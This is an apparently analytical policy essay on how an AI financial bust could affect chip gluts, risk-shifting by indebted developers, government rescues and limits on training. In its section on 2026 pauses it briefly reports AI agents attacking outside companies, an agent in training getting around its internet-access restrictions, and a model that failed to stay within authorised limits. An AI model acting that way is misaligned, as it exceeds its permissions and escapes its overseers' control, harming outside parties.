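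An AI glut could also leave a much smaller share of capacity idle than the fibre glut did. Only 2.7% of American fibre was in use in 2002, and an AI bust would be very unlikely to leave 97% of chips idle. If customers were using two-thirds of all AI chips and demand doubled each year, they would need the rest in about seven months. Even if demand stood still, the surplus would start to shrink as chips wore out.

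### Rents and hedges in 2026

A glut should lower both the hourly rent for chips and the share of chips in use. Both are hard for outsiders to observe, because most large customers rent under private multi-year contracts and hyperscalers use many of their chips themselves. A few spare chips can therefore rent at a low price even when data centres are nearly full.

Owners were at least worried that rents would fall. On 1 November 2026, EconoTimes' *Investors Seek AI Hedges as Tech Stocks Fall* reported that Jump Trading, a large trading firm, was designing contracts that would pay out if the price of computing fell. Data centres and neoclouds had also asked another firm, Susquehanna, for ways to offset their exposure to chips. This interest in hedging is only weak evidence that rents had already fallen.

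Some of the other evidence suggests that computing capacity is scarce. A developer had just signed the Hut 8 lease, and Oracle's site in New Mexico was short of power, not tenants. But Nvidia's promise to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity could hide idle chips for years, because CoreWeave would be paid whether or not anyone used them.

### Where the idle chips would go

Whether a bankrupt company's chips could train a frontier model depends on who buys them and in what quantity. Frontier training takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data over fast, expensive networks. If a court sold a whole data centre to Microsoft, the chips and their network would stay together. If it auctioned the chips in lots of a few hundred, each buyer could run finished models for customers or train small ones, but could not train a frontier model.

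Kshirsagar doubts that newcomers could use "three-year-old chips at firesale prices" to challenge the largest companies, which can easily afford the newest hardware. That seems right for the frontier. But the halt treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would apply far below the frontier, at 10^24 operations. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, performs very roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training. The number of chip-hours needed to reach the limit is therefore:

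10^24 / (4 × 10^14 × 3,600) ≈ 694,000

A thousand such chips would get there in 29 days. At the hypothetical rent of $1.20 per chip per hour, renting them would cost about $830,000. A training run 100 times larger would need 100,000 chips for the same month, all in one cluster or closely linked, and no buyer could assemble that from auction lots. So a bust that scattered chips would let many more people break a strict treaty, but would hardly help anyone reach the frontier.

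It would also make the treaty harder to enforce, because inspectors would want to know where every advanced chip is, and that is easier with six large owners than with six hundred small ones. Chips, unlike undersea cables, can also be flown to another country. The US government already restricts exports of advanced chips, and it could review foreign purchases as it did with Global Crossing. But Global Crossing spent 21 months in bankruptcy before the regulator consented to its sale. Even if a chip lasted five years, a delay that long would take up more than a third of its life, so creditors would press officials to approve any buyer quickly.

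Ramzanali proposes that public institutions buy some of the equipment. He thinks neoclouds and companies set up to own single data centres could become insolvent in a crash, and that buyers might then get their assets at severe discounts, perhaps in court-ordered auctions. Congress could authorise the national laboratories and state computing centres to bid, though he warns them not to push prices up. They would run the equipment as a public cloud that researchers could use at a reasonable price. The National AI Research Resource, which already gives scientists access to computing, could serve as the framework.

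The plan is about concentrated corporate power and scientific research, and it would keep the chips at work. If researchers used them for weather forecasting or medicine, the effect on frontier training might be small. A public owner could also refuse to rent out thousands of chips for one large run, and it would have little reason to hide what was running from inspectors. But the cloud's managers would need users to justify their budget, and they could end up wanting large AI projects as much as any private landlord does. (Government purchases can also be a form of rescue, which the next section covers.)

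### When idle chips would lead to more training

A developer that is short of cash often couldn't save money by cutting training, which would otherwise be the first thing it cut. Developers have committed years in advance to pay for computing power, and many of these contracts require payment whether or not the developer uses the chips. Under such a contract, the cost of a training run is whatever the developer could have earned by using the chips for something else.

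If a training run needs 10 million chip-hours and customers would pay $3 for each, the developer gives up $30 million of sales to train the model. If a glut lowers the price to $1.20, the developer gives up $12 million. If no customer wants the chips, the run costs only the extra electricity. A developer with idle chips and a fixed bill would have a strong reason to train something, especially when a better model might bring customers back.

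This is the best argument that a bust would add to the pressure to scale, but idle chips only allow more training runs of about the present size. Somebody would still have to build the next, much larger cluster, and a glut would delay it, since few investors will pay for new chips while old ones are cheap to rent. After the telecoms crash, companies laid comparatively little new fibre for most of a decade. In 2011 they installed an estimated 19 million miles in the United States, more than in any of the previous ten years.

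A cap on the size of training runs would face less pressure from idle capacity than a limit on all training, because a developer could obey the cap and still fill its chips with smaller runs and experiments. Some of those experiments might find better algorithms, which would reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model.

### Why a nearly insolvent firm favours long shots

Debt gives a company another reason to take risks. Suppose a company owes 100. It has a safe plan that will yield 80, and a long shot with a 20% chance of yielding 200 and an 80% chance of yielding nothing. The long shot is worth 40 on average (0.2 × 200), so an owner with no debt would choose the safe plan.

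The owners of the indebted company would prefer the long shot. Under the safe plan, the lenders take all 80 and the owners get nothing. If the long shot succeeds, the lenders take the 100 they are owed and the owners keep the other 100, so the long shot is worth 20 to the owners on average.

| | Worth in all | Worth to lenders | Worth to owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe plan | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Long shot | 40 | 20 | 20 |

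The owners gain 20 by choosing it, and the lenders lose 60. Economists call this risk-shifting, or gambling for resurrection.

Owners can prefer the long shot even when the company is solvent. If it owes *D*, where *D* is less than 80, the safe plan leaves the owners 80 − *D*, and the long shot is worth 0.2 × (200 − *D*) to them. They do better with the long shot when *D* is more than 50. A company that owed 60 could repay everything under the safe plan and have 20 left over, but its owners would still prefer the long shot, which is worth 28 to them.

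For an AI developer, the long shot could be one last large training run, or a model released without the usual months of testing. Some of the losses from a dangerous model would fall on people who never lent the company money. A developer with a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars might be careful anyway to protect it, but a nearly bankrupt developer lacks that reason for caution.

The model fits some AI companies better than others. CoreWeave and Oracle carry heavy debts but don't train frontier models, so they would more likely gamble by building data centers without tenants or renting to anyone who pays. The independent developers have raised much of their money by selling shares, and shareholders can't force a company into bankruptcy. But these developers have also committed to buying computing power, which works much like debt because they owe the same amount whether they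 do well or badly. The model fits OpenAI best because it has large commitments and continuing losses.

### What lenders can do about it

Lenders can see the problem too, and in the example they stand to lose 60 from the long shot, so they would either refuse to fund it or write a contract that forbids it. They could also forgive part of the debt. If they cut it from 100 to 45, the owners would get 35 from the safe plan and only 31 from the long shot, so they would choose the safe plan. The lenders would then collect 45, more than the 20 they could expect from the long shot.

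Studies disagree on whether companies take more risks when they are in financial trouble. *Empirical Evidence of Risk Shifting in Financially Distressed Firms* (Eisdorfer 2008) used 40 years of data on American companies and found that distressed ones invested more when uncertainty rose, which is consistent with gambling. *Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje 2016) looked at oil and gas companies, which can drill in proven fields or take more risk by exploring for new ones. It found that they took fewer risks as they approached distress, especially when they had borrowed from banks or had to repay soon.

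CoreWeave has large repayments due in 2027, so its lenders will soon have a chance to set conditions, which should restrain the company. Lenders to a single data centre have much less control over the developer that rents it. They want the rent, so they may welcome a risky model that keeps the tenant in business for another year. Hundreds of bondholders and private funds would also find it hard to agree on forgiving a debt, even if all of them would gain.

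Idle chips and debt are worse together than either would be alone. A lack of cash usually limits how much a company can gamble, but a developer that has already committed to pay for its chips can use the idle ones to make a risky bet on further scaling without a new loan.

### Financial distress and safety

Companies can also become more dangerous without deciding to gamble, if they postpone maintenance, lose experienced staff or spend less on checking. The classic study, Nancy Rose's *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), compared the finances and safety records of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986. It found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other incidents, and that the relationship was clearest among the smaller carriers.

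Bad management could cause both losses and accidents, so the correlation doesn't prove that a lack of money makes flying more dangerous. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, came closer to isolating the effect of money. They found that workers suffered more injuries when their employers had more debt or their employers' cash flow dropped, and fewer when extra cash came in.

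Bankruptcy itself may make an AI company less dangerous. *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (Phillips and Sertsios, 2013) found that airlines' service, measured by lost baggage and late flights, got worse in financial distress but improved in bankruptcy. Those are measures of quality, not safety. If AI companies behaved similarly, the most dangerous time would be the months before bankruptcy, while managers were still trying to avoid it.

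AI developers face weaker checks against cutting corners than airlines do. Aviation inspectors can ground an aeroplane, and passengers avoid an airline after a crash. Outside evaluators had only begun to work inside AI companies in 2026, and a developer in trouble could dismiss its safety researchers without any customer noticing for months.

### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down for safety reasons in 2026, when they had plenty of money. After its agents attacked outside companies in July, OpenAI put a two-week pause on the training meant to prepare its latest models for release. It also delayed its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security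 efforts* (2026).

OpenAI went further in September. It paused training with tools for its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). A few days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model didn't reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

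All of this happened before the Nasdaq reached its record on 6 October. The pauses are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up time and revenue for safety. But the incidents that led to the pauses happened in the same prosperous months, so wealth didn't make the companies careful enough to prevent them.

A pause would be harder to afford in a bust. Suppose a developer pays $500 million a month for chips. Two idle weeks would cost it about $250 million, which is about 1% of its cash if it has $20 billion but a quarter if it has $1 billion. Investors might also be waiting for the shelved model before they put in more money.

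A developer short of money might lose less ground by pausing, because its rivals would be short of money too. That wouldn't help much if one of those rivals was Alphabet, which could keep paying for training with its advertising revenue.

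## Whether governments would rescue AI companies, and on what terms

A developer without Alphabet's advertising revenue might turn to the government. Public money could let the developer pause without going bankrupt, or pay for a training run that private lenders had refused to fund. The outcome would depend on the terms, which have varied greatly in past government rescues.

### The forms a rescue can take

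| Form | What the government does | Example from 2008 and 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | Lends when private lenders won't | $17.4 billion offered to General Motors (GM) and Chrysler |
| Guarantee | Promises to cover losses or repay a debt | Cover for most of the losses on about $300 billion of Citigroup's assets |
| Equity | Buys shares | $125 billion of preferred shares in nine large US banks |
| Purchase contract | Buys the company's products | An early order for some 17,600 American cars for federal agencies |
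| Regulatory relief | Relaxes or speeds up a rule | Approval over one weekend for Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, with access to central bank loans |

*How Congress’s Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, by Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer, cites the law professor Cheryl Block's distinction between overt help, such as a loan, and covert help, such as a looser rule, a tax break or protection from competitors. Newspapers can report the cost of a loan, but covert help can keep the same company alive without anyone voting to rescue it.

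A company is "too big to fail" if its collapse would hurt so many others that a government would rather pay to prevent it. This depends more on the company's connections to others than on its size. On 15 September 2008 the US government let the investment bank Lehman Brothers go bankrupt. The next day a fund that had lent to Lehman could no longer repay its savers in full, though they had treated it as being as safe as a bank account. Investors pulled their money out of similar funds, which ordinary companies relied on for short-term loans. That evening the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, agreed to lend $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had sold credit default swaps to banks around the world.

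Expecting a rescue changes behaviour long before a company gets into trouble. Suppose lenders think a company has a 6% chance of defaulting in a given year, and that they would then lose 60 cents of each dollar. They need an extra 3.6% a year in interest to break even. If they believe the government would rescue the company in half of such cases, they need only 1.8%. On $50 billion of debt, the company saves $900 million a year and can borrow more to build more, although the government has spent nothing. This effect, which economists call moral hazard, would add to the pressure to scale even if the rescue never came. The price of insuring CoreWeave's debt in late November 2026 suggests that few investors were counting on a rescue of that company.

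### The American bank rescues

The House of Representatives rejected a $700 billion rescue fund on 29 September 2008, and the Dow Jones share index fell by 7% that day. The House approved a revised version four days later. The fund was the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP). Congress later lowered the ceiling to $475 billion, and the Treasury paid out about $443 billion:

- about $245 billion to banks, more than 700 of them through the main programme;
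- about $80 billion to carmakers and their finance companies;
- about $68 billion to AIG;
- the rest to credit markets and to homeowners behind on their mortgages.

The Treasury put roughly $190 billion more into Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two mortgage companies it had taken over. The Federal Reserve lent far larger sums for short periods. *No More Bailouts*, from PERI, a research institute at the University of Massachusetts, gives a total of up to $29 trillion for the whole crisis. Totals that large usually count a short loan again each time the borrower renews it. A bank that borrowed $1 billion overnight for 250 nights would add $250 billion to the total, though it never owed more than $1 billion at a time.

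In return for the main investments, banks paid the Treasury a dividend of 5% a year, which rose to 9% after five years to encourage them to repay. The Treasury also received the right to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price. Banks had to limit their top executives' pay and ask permission to raise dividends. They did not have to lend the money, and the Treasury only asked the largest banks for monthly figures on their lending.

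Defenders of the 2008 rescue point out that the panic ended and that the Treasury got back about $275 billion from the banks, more than it had put in. Critics reply that this profit doesn't account for the risk taxpayers took, that AIG's trading partners were paid in full, and that millions of families lost their homes anyway. Ramzanali adds that the largest banks are now bigger than they were before 2008. When Silicon Valley Bank, which served venture capital firms, failed in 2023, regulators guaranteed even deposits above the legal insurance limit. The two sides are mostly describing different effects of the rescue, which cost taxpayers little but also gave lenders good reason to expect another.

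### Britain's demand for more lending

In October 2008 the British government agreed to invest up to £37 billion in Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds TSB and HBOS, the last two of which were merging. In return, the banks had to lower bonuses and, unlike bailed-out American banks, keep mortgages and small-business loans available at 2007 levels for three years.

In early 2009, RBS and Lloyds signed legal commitments to lend an extra £39 billion over the following year, £27 billion of it to businesses, in exchange for government insurance against losses on bad loans. Both banks missed the business target, partly because companies were repaying old loans faster than they took out new ones. The government then switched to targets for gross lending, which do not subtract repayments.

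This is the clearest precedent for the fear that a rescue would lead to more AI development. Ministers had just paid for the consequences of reckless lending, and their regulators wanted the banks to build bigger reserves against losses. Ministers still pushed the banks to lend more, because a shortage of credit was putting people out of work.

But the analogy is imperfect, because bank loans kept other employers in business, whereas a larger training run does little to help other businesses survive. A government that had rescued an AI developer would more likely demand construction jobs, cheap services or a lead over China. The British lending targets were also hard to enforce when banks couldn't find enough creditworthy borrowers. A training target would be easier to enforce, since a developer can train a model without first finding a customer.

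### The carmakers and the fuel standard

The American car rescue is the best example of a government getting an industry to accept stricter rules while some of its companies depended on public money. In December 2008, after a rescue bill had failed in the Senate, President Bush offered GM and Chrysler loans from TARP. Both had to produce plans for becoming profitable, cut their debts and bring labour costs into line with those at foreign rivals' American factories. The Obama administration rejected the plans in March 2009, and GM's chief executive, Rick Wagoner, resigned at its request.

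On 19 May 2009 President Obama announced that new cars and light trucks would have to average 35.5 miles per gallon by 2016. Congress had required 35 by 2020. Ten carmakers supported the new standard. Chrysler was already bankrupt, and GM filed for bankruptcy 13 days later.

The aid explains only part of this. Of the ten companies, only GM and Chrysler depended on rescue loans. Toyota, Honda, BMW and Ford accepted the same standard without them. All ten faced a 2007 Supreme Court ruling that the federal government could regulate greenhouse gases from cars. California was also close to getting permission for its own limits, which more than a dozen other states planned to copy. The industry had already lost lawsuits to block those limits. One national standard was better for the companies than two, and California agreed to accept cars that met it. Accounts of the deal tend to give the courts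 and California at least as much credit as the rescue. The rescue probably helped by silencing two companies that would otherwise have been among the loudest opponents.

One rescue contract did reward better fuel economy. The Italian carmaker Fiat received 20% of the new Chrysler and could earn another 15% in three steps, one of which was to build a 40-mile-per-gallon car in the United States. Fiat completed that step by early 2012.

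None of this required anyone to sell fewer cars. A fuel standard changes the product, as a rule on safety testing would change an AI model, whereas a cap on training would prevent some products from existing. A closer parallel to a cap is GM's restructuring, which cut its American brands from eight to four and closed factories because officials wanted a smaller company that could support itself. A Treasury that wanted its money back from an AI developer might likewise tell it to spend less on training. So governments do not always require rescued companies to grow. Britain wanted more lending to help the wider economy, while the United States wanted a GM that wouldn't need a second rescue.

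The Treasury sold its last GM shares in December 2013, but the fuel standard still applied in 2016 because officials had written it as a regulation for the whole industry. If they had made it a condition of GM's loan, GM could have escaped it by repaying.

### The argument over an AI rescue

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she hoped the federal government might guarantee the financing of data centres and chips. Ramzanali recounts that OpenAI retreated from the remark and the White House disavowed it. David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be no federal bailout. He reasoned that the country had at least five major frontier developers, and that if one failed, the others would take its place.

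Tech Oversight Project's *If Big Tech Wants Taxpayers to Subsidize Them* (2025), a campaign group's statement, described Friar's remark as a call for a bailout. That slightly overstates it, because OpenAI wasn't failing and she was talking about cheaper loans. But a guarantee costs the government nothing until the borrower can't pay, and then it becomes a rescue that requires no vote. Ramzanali also found that J.P. Morgan's analysts had added up what every kind of investor could contribute to the AI build-out and come up $1.4 trillion short. They labelled the gap a need for "Alternative Capital/Government". This was an assumption in a forecast, and no government had agreed to fill the gap.

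Other critics think the rescue has already begun. In *You may already be bailing out the AI business*, an opinion piece in Mint, Sarah West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argue that regulatory changes and public funds will protect the companies if private investors pull back. A presidential order encourages agencies to support data centres with loans, guarantees, grants and purchase agreements. About 40 states give data centres tax breaks. In Missouri, a data centre that costs $25 million and creates ten jobs can avoid all state and local sales tax.

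Most of this is subsidy and not rescue, since the companies that received it were growing quickly. The measures that Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer list from the summer and autumn of 2026 are harder to classify:

- The Senate passed a bill that would make it easier to build the energy supply for data centres. The House had yet to vote on it when they wrote.
- Over the summer the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, signalled that some data-centre debt would be exempt from important rules.
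- On 12 November, with AI shares falling, the White House urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents.

Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer read all three as a covert rescue. The timing of the last one supports their reading, as does its conflict with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's promise in September that the government would not be a "liability shield" for AI companies (Pringle, 2026, *If AI is going to destroy humanity*). But the energy bill would help healthy and weak developers alike, and the administration had favoured lighter rules for AI long before the sell-off.

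Opponents of a rescue organised early. On 21 October 2026 the Open Markets Institute published *Brace for Impact*, written with Americans for Financial Reform. Both groups favour tighter control of finance and large companies. They recommend that failing AI firms get no support to stay in business, that courts wind them up in an orderly way, and that federal help go to workers, households and communities, according to Common Dreams' *Working People Will Pay a High Price*.

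A week later, a draft resolution by progressive House Democrats, led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters, became public. According to Common Dreams' *We Cannot Let History Repeat Itself*, the draft says Congress must refuse funds or "exceptional regulatory support" to companies and financial institutions that face insolvency because of AI. Nobody had introduced the resolution by then, and it wouldn't be binding. Casar wanted a vote early in the new Congress, mainly to put members on record.

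Opposition to a rescue also comes from the right. In *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, the conservative commentator Daniel Horowitz writes that lenders and investors should absorb their own losses. He recalls that anger over the 2008 rescues helped create the Tea Party movement, and warns that each commitment the government makes now will make it harder to let the companies fail later.

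Promises not to rescue companies have a poor record. In Polychroniou's *Taxpayers Must Not Be on the Hook*, the economist Gerald Epstein says that governments feel compelled to act in a panic, whatever rules they have set themselves. He still wants a rule against rescues, and he expects the Trump administration to push for a rescue if AI fails. In 2008 the House voted down a bank bailout, then passed a revised version four days later. The draft resolution is least believable where it covers financial institutions, because refusing to help a bank in a crash could bring down others that had never lent to a data centre.

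### Washington and Nvidia

In November 2026 the administration intervened at Nvidia, although the company was in no danger of failing and had just reported a quarterly profit of $65.3 billion. Its share price had fallen sharply, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned. On 17 November Nvidia's chairman indicated that the board did not intend to bring him back.

President Trump publicly urged the board to reinstate Huang, and Vice President Vance contacted directors, according to a Reuters report cited in Khaama Press' *Nvidia Reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO After Trump Intervention*. The board unanimously reinstated him on 23 November. Nvidia's shares rose 31% that day, adding nearly $1 trillion to its value. "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do," Trump said, according to AP's *Trump says ‘I believe my intervention was very important’ to Nvidia board*. The board said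 it was satisfied that Huang could lead the company and that it saw no risk to national security after hearing from senior officials.

The Hindustan Times commentary *Jensen Huang's bail-out will not be the AI boom's last* treats this as a rescue and expects more. Nvidia received no money and didn't need any, so it wasn't a rescue in the usual sense. Still, it is good evidence that this president will step in to support an AI company's share price well before a bust. The commentary's unpleasant lesson is that executives can protect themselves by becoming so important to their companies that the market would fall without them.

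Trump then said he had thought about a public stake in Nvidia and that it was "probably not too late". He had not raised the idea with the company. On 1 December the news site Semafor reported that senior officials said people should take the remark seriously, but Bessent has argued that Nvidia doesn't need government aid, according to Townhall's *Trump Pushes Federal Stake in Nvidia As Cabinet Official Warns Against It* (2026). By 2 December the government had made no offer.

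The model for a rescue would be the government's August 2025 deal with Intel, in which it took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker for $8.9 billion. Of this, $5.7 billion was grant money already awarded but not yet paid, and $3.2 billion came from a programme for secure chips, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The administration therefore didn't need a new vote in Congress. Intel's board felt it had little choice. According to board papers that came out in a shareholder lawsuit, described in *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026), a government lawyer told Intel's finance chief not to mistake the talks for a negotiation, and the finance chief was advised that a refusal would have consequences.

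A similar 9.9% stake in Nvidia would cost roughly $400 billion, almost as much as TARP paid out, since a 31% rise that added nearly $1 trillion to Nvidia's value implies the company is worth about $4 trillion. Unless Congress approved the money, the government would have to offer Nvidia something else for the shares, such as permission to sell more chips abroad.

### Whether a stake brings power or a reason not to use it

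A government can cap AI training by law without owning a developer, but a rescue could make that easier. The company would be in a poor position to object, officials would see its accounts, and they could insist on inspectors in its data centres before paying.

The rescue would also expose the government to losses from a limit, and the size of those losses would depend on the form of the rescue. Suppose a developer owes $100 billion, and a limit on training would reduce the value of its assets by $20 billion. The government either owns 10% of the shares or has guaranteed the debt. The amounts below are in billions of dollars.

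| | Healthy developer | Weak developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assets before the limit | 130 | 105 |
| Assets after the limit | 110 | 85 |
| Government's loss on a 10% stake | 2 | 0.5 |
| Government's loss on a guarantee | 0 | 15 |

A government that owns shares in a weak developer gives up little by restricting it, because the shares are worth little. A government that acts as guarantor loses nothing while the developer is healthy, but has to pay $15 billion if the limit pushes a weak developer into default. Guarantees would therefore discourage limits most during a bust. They are also the easiest help to give, because they cost nothing at first, and they are what Friar asked for. A government that feared a catastrophe might accept a $15 billion loss, but one that was unsure about the danger would find the potential loss a convenient reason to wait.

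Some of the US government's financial interests in the AI industry already give it a reason to avoid limits. Since January 2026 it has taken a share of the proceeds when companies sell certain AI chips to China, an estimated 15% to 20%, according to Mint's *Maybe I should do it* (2026). Stricter export controls would reduce that income. IBTimes UK notes that a stake in Nvidia would create a similar conflict, because the government decides where the company may sell. In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI, with other developers contributing similar stakes to a public fund. Americans would share in the profits, so a limit on training would cost them money too.

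Owners can also choose not to use their power. The Obama administration held about 61% of GM after its bankruptcy but promised to stay out of its daily business. Britain put its bank shares in a separate company with orders to manage them commercially, and it sold the last of its RBS shares only in 2025. The US government's stake in Intel is passive as well. The exception is its "golden share" in US Steel, which Yeni Şafak's *Trump seriously considering US equity stake in Nvidia, report says* lists among the government's recent stakes. A golden share lets its holder veto certain decisions. It need not be worth anything, so the holder can restrict the company without losing money on the share. An AI version could require official consent for any training run above a set size. The US Steel veto was written for the opposite purpose, to stop the company from closing plants or moving jobs abroad.

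The terms a government demands therefore depend mostly on what it wanted before the rescue. The Obama administration had wanted cleaner cars. The Trump administration has said it wants to keep ahead of China in AI, and it used its influence in dealings with Intel and Nvidia to get shares and to bring back a chief executive. A rescue before January 2029 would probably come with terms that reward growth. The House, which Democrats will control from January 2027, could attach other terms, but only if the rescue needed new money from Congress.

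### Rescues in a sector bust and in an economy-wide crash

In a sector bust, the government could let AI companies fail. Sacks's argument is strong here, because customers of a bankrupt developer could switch to a rival and a court could sell the developer's data centres. After 2000, the US government let many internet and telephone companies go bankrupt, and WorldCom's network kept running during its bankruptcy. If the government did step in, it would do so by choice, most likely citing national security, and it would have time to set terms.

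The liquidation that the Open Markets Institute recommends would be harder to carry out for a frontier developer than for a telephone company. The developer's most valuable asset might be its model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough chips could run the model. A bankruptcy court normally sells assets to the highest bidder. Officials who had restricted chip exports for years would be very unlikely to let the weights be sold that way, so the government might have to take part in the sale even if it refused to save the company.

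Sacks's argument would fail in an economy-wide crash, because the companies meant to replace a failed developer could be failing too. The government would first rescue the banks, insurers and funds that had lent to the industry. Rescuing a lender would give officials no direct say over AI training, but they could still acquire data centres, as the Federal Reserve acquired mortgage assets from the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. A government that owned thousands of chips would have to decide whom to rent them to.

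The speed of the collapse would affect the terms. The largest banks received their money within days, on easy conditions, because a run on them could have started at any moment. During the same crash, GM and Chrysler waited months while officials rejected their plans, replaced an executive and restructured their debts. A failing AI developer would be more like GM, because it has no depositors who could withdraw their money overnight and its chips would still be there a week later. Officials would therefore have time to negotiate a limit on training, if they wanted one.

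## What lawmakers would want to regulate after a bust

Officials who rescued a developer would set terms to prevent whatever they thought had gone wrong, and after a bust they would mostly blame the borrowing. Limits on training address a different worry, that AI will become too capable to control. Falling share prices would make that worry look less urgent to most people, as Ellen conceded about rules aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI). So a bust could push lawmakers to regulate without making limits on training more likely.

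### Who would lose credibility

Leicht described this problem in *Bubble Politics* soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, when policymakers kept asking whether the model was a flop. He thinks a bust would hurt AI policy much more than AI itself.

Investors have to bet on particular companies and buildings rather than on "AI being a big deal", he points out, and many of those bets contradict one another. Gulf states are building data centres to serve the whole world, while smaller countries pay for their own so that they won't depend on anyone else's. If one group is right, the other has wasted much of its money. As it becomes clear which bets are losing, investors sell them, which makes other investors nervous. Politicians who had helped the industry with permits and subsidies then go quiet, which scares investors further. All of this could happen while models keep improving.

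Leicht expects four political consequences:

- People who told governments that AI would be bigger than expected lose credibility. They often cited investment figures as evidence, and officials keep old memos.
- Support for the industry loses its political cover. Environmentalists, copyright holders and unions who lost earlier fights say the crash proves them right.
- Policy on catastrophic risks suffers, because the case for it depends on rapid progress. It had few friends to begin with, since the right dislikes regulation and the left doubts that AI is as powerful as Silicon Valley claims.
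- Populist measures gain, because a politician can wave away the experts and crack down on an industry that voters dislike.

The third consequence matters most for an international limit. Leicht knows that a fall in CoreWeave's bonds is no evidence about what a model can do, but he thinks repeating this in public would only annoy policymakers. He advises people who made aggressive forecasts to keep quiet for a while and come back when the conversation picks up. This may protect their reputations, but if everyone who had worked on a halt treaty followed it after a bust, nobody would be there to give the treaty to a senator while Kingdon's window was open.

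Leicht also writes that "a little bubble burst could even prove productive" if serious people keep their credibility. Policymakers tend to judge AI by the products on sale, but some of the worst dangers may come from models that developers use internally before releasing them. A burst might break that habit. However, he seems to mean something closer to a correction than a bust, and he has just argued that serious people would find it hard to keep their credibility.

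### What Congress has been advised to do

If lawmakers did look for proposals after a bust, the fullest set is in Ramzanali's paper and has eight parts. The last column of the table is an estimate of how each part would affect frontier training, which Ramzanali doesn't address.

| Proposal | Main concern | Likely effect on frontier training |
|---|---|---|
| Ban circular investment if it helped cause the crash, make borrowers disclose hidden debts, stop state subsidies | Finance | Less money for it |
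| Prosecute fraud | Finance | Little |
| Turn stranded data centres into a public cloud | Public computing | Small, depending on who uses it |
| Pay for AI research in fields such as medicine and weather | Research | Little |
| Expand unemployment insurance, create public jobs for digital workers, end workplace surveillance | Workers | None |
| Separate AI developers from data-centre owners | Competition | Higher costs, perhaps much higher |
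| Regulate chips, cloud computing and AI models as utilities, under a new agency | Competition | Mixed |
| Ban advertising, prices and wages based on surveillance | Privacy | Less income for companies that live on advertising |

Five of the eight concern finance, workers or competition, and none restricts what a model can do. Separating developers from data centres would probably slow training the most. Alphabet would have to sell its cloud and chip businesses, Nvidia would have to sell its stakes in dozens of AI companies, and OpenAI would have to leave its data-centre ventures. Developers could no longer count on their suppliers to fund them. But they could still rent as many chips as they could afford, so training could grow as fast as before once investors returned.

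Some of the utility rules would help anyone who later wanted an international limit on AI. Ramzanali would require cloud companies to identify their customers, and treaty inspectors would want to know who was renting thousands of chips. A new agency for digital markets would also have staff who understood the industry. But the requirement that developers serve all customers on equal terms might hinder a limit by spreading powerful models more widely.

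Ramzanali also names terrorism with AI-designed biological agents as a separate crisis that deserves its own planning. But he told Hendrix (2026), in *What to Do If the AI Bubble Bursts*, that people reacting to a crisis lack "the imaginative capacity to think about the big ideas". If he is right, Congress will respond to a financial crash with the plans it already has for one, which are about finance.

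In *Policymakers Have to Prepare Now for When the AI Bubble Bursts*, MacCarthy (2025) first proposes that data centres pay for their grid connections in advance and guarantee a minimum payment, so that households' electricity bills don't end up covering power stations nobody needs. He also wants governments to consider buying distressed energy plants, and to support the use of AI in hospitals, schools and public services. He opposes subsidies for ever-larger models because he thinks existing ones are "probably about as good as they are going to get", though models have improved a great deal since he wrote that in November 2025. He wouldn't forbid scaling, because he considers it wasteful rather than dangerous.

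### The view that the bubble is the danger

Scherer goes further in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, published on the blog of the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of mostly left-leaning legal scholars. He argues that policymakers should openly reject the idea that AI is about to transform the economy, because anyone who accepts it ends up debating on the industry's terms. He criticises Bernie Sanders for warning that AI could replace 97 million American jobs, a figure Sanders's staff got by asking ChatGPT, and for meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky, who predicts that superintelligent AI would kill everyone.

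Scherer's financial argument is much stronger than the technical one. Many data-centre loans fall due within a few years, so a crash could come even if AI does transform the economy, but later than lenders expected.

His technical argument is that language models only predict text and understand nothing, so they can't be reliable enough to replace many workers or to threaten humanity. He cites a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down by 19%, but it covered only 16 experienced programmers using tools from early 2025, so it provides little evidence about later systems. A machine can also do damage without understanding anything. The OpenAI agents that broke into outside companies in July 2026 were language models connected to other software.

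A bust would make Scherer look right. If a senator then asked him about a treaty on superintelligence, he would probably call it another product of the hype. Yet the politicians most hostile to the industry don't divide neatly into those who fear AI and those who think it is overrated. Greg Casar is behind both the bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and the draft resolution against rescuing AI companies. If voters turned on the industry, he could push both at once. Leicht treats populism and catastrophic-risk policy as rivals, but Casar is at least one counterexample.

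### Whether the incidents of 2026 would keep the danger in view

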